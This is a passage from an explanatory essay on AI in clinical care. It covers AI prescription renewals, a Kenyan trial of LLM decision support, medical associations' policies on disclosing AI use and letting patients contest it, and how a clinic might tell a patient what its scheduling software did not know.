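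A patient without a regular doctor may also have nobody to notice a mistake. When Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, the company doesn't alert the doctor who originally wrote it, and leaves patients to tell their doctor themselves. It sends its renewals to a national database that other clinics' systems can read, and it limits consecutive renewals so that patients see a doctor periodically. Neither measure helps much if a patient has no doctor to see. Downing suggests asking who pays for such a service, because a company that also sells to insurers might put lower spending on drugs ahead of patients' health.

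*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one of the few large trials in a place with limited resources. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but do not have a medical degree, at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Some officers used an LLM and the others did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08). Reviewers found no sign of harm from the AI.

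This result suggests that access to software does not by itself guarantee better health. The trial doesn't test the argument from access, because every patient in it saw a clinician. A fair test would compare AI-only care with what patients would otherwise get, which for some is a long wait and for others is no care at all.

In October 2026, Jacqueline Kitulu, the World Medical Association's outgoing president, said that technology cannot compensate for health systems that fail at the first point of care, and called for investment in primary care and its staff instead (Kitulu, 2026, *Valedictory Speech by Dr Jacqueline Kitulu, MBS, OGW*). That may well be the better long-term remedy, but it does not help a patient whose tablets are about to run out. In its statement, the association calls for AI suited to places with few resources but makes no exception to physician review for them.

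### What Joan may know, ask for and contest

Patients could also share in the final decision. The World Medical Association holds that doctors should tell patients about AI's role in their care where possible. It also says patients should be able, "where feasible", to refuse the use of AI and ask for a human-only assessment, and to dispute recommendations they believe are wrong. When a full technical explanation is impractical, the association accepts "consent for governance", in which patients trust physicians, institutions and regulators to protect them.

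The AMA's policy comes closer to addressing scheduling. It calls for disclosure whenever AI affects "access to care", and for patients to be able to request another review by a licensed clinician. Software that ranks patients by urgency affects access, and an overbooking program arguably does too, since it affects who is likely to wait. A clinic that followed the policy would have to disclose its use of AI scheduling, even though US device law treats the scheduler as administrative.

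Telling Joan could also prevent an error, because she knows about her knee replacement, which the software did not take into account. When the clinic offers her a Friday visit, it could write: "Software suggested this time based on your message. It did not have records from other hospitals. If you have had surgery recently or feel worse, call the nurse now." This is more useful than a general notice that the clinic uses AI, because she learns which fact might change the suggestion.

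A patient's right to contest the schedule has limits. If one patient gets an earlier slot, another may have to wait longer, and people who are confident, fluent in English or free to make phone calls will probably contest more often. Before it moves a patient who complains, the clinic therefore has to reassess how urgent that patient's case is and compare it with the case of the patient who would be displaced.

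The simulated calls to doctors' offices and the study of unaided triage nurses showed that human assessment is not always fairer or more accurate. A second review helps little if the nurse sees the same screen and approves the same rating. The reviewer should ask Joan for new information before looking at the software's answer.

Letting patients ask for a nurse need not take much staff time. If the clinic had 120 proposals a day and 5% of the affected patients asked for a nurse, five-minute calls would take 30 minutes a day. If 30% asked, the calls would take three hours and might delay care for patients who did not complain.

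The ethical principles are much better developed than the evidence about what patients want. Surveys the AMA cites found that nine in ten patients consider privacy a right and nearly 75% of people worry about the privacy of their health data. These results do not show how many patients would want to know that software had placed them in a queue, or would accept a later appointment in exchange for a human assessment. Patients do act on their own judgment, as many users of the Covid-19 triage tool did, but ignoring advice at home is easier than contesting a priority a clinic has already set.

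### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over accuracy is about how often reviewers correct the software's errors and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones. Both rates will differ by task, and probably by reviewer. Trials would need an AI-only arm, current models and a count of harm to patients. Few have measured harm. In the review by Strong and colleagues, only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions defined effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes.

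Parsons and Rodman's case depends partly on whether being answerable makes clinicians reason better. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* randomized participants in an online simulation to different ways of assigning responsibility. It did not measure how responsible they felt, so it cannot confirm that feeling responsible affects diagnosis. Researchers could also ask doctors and patients why plans departed from guidelines, to learn how many departures served the patient's aims and how many were oversights.

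The dispute over access depends on what patients would get without the software and whether clinics that adopt it later employ fewer clinicians. As for patients' own authority, nobody yet knows how many errors people like Joan would catch if a clinic told them what its software had not seen, or which patients would never make the call.
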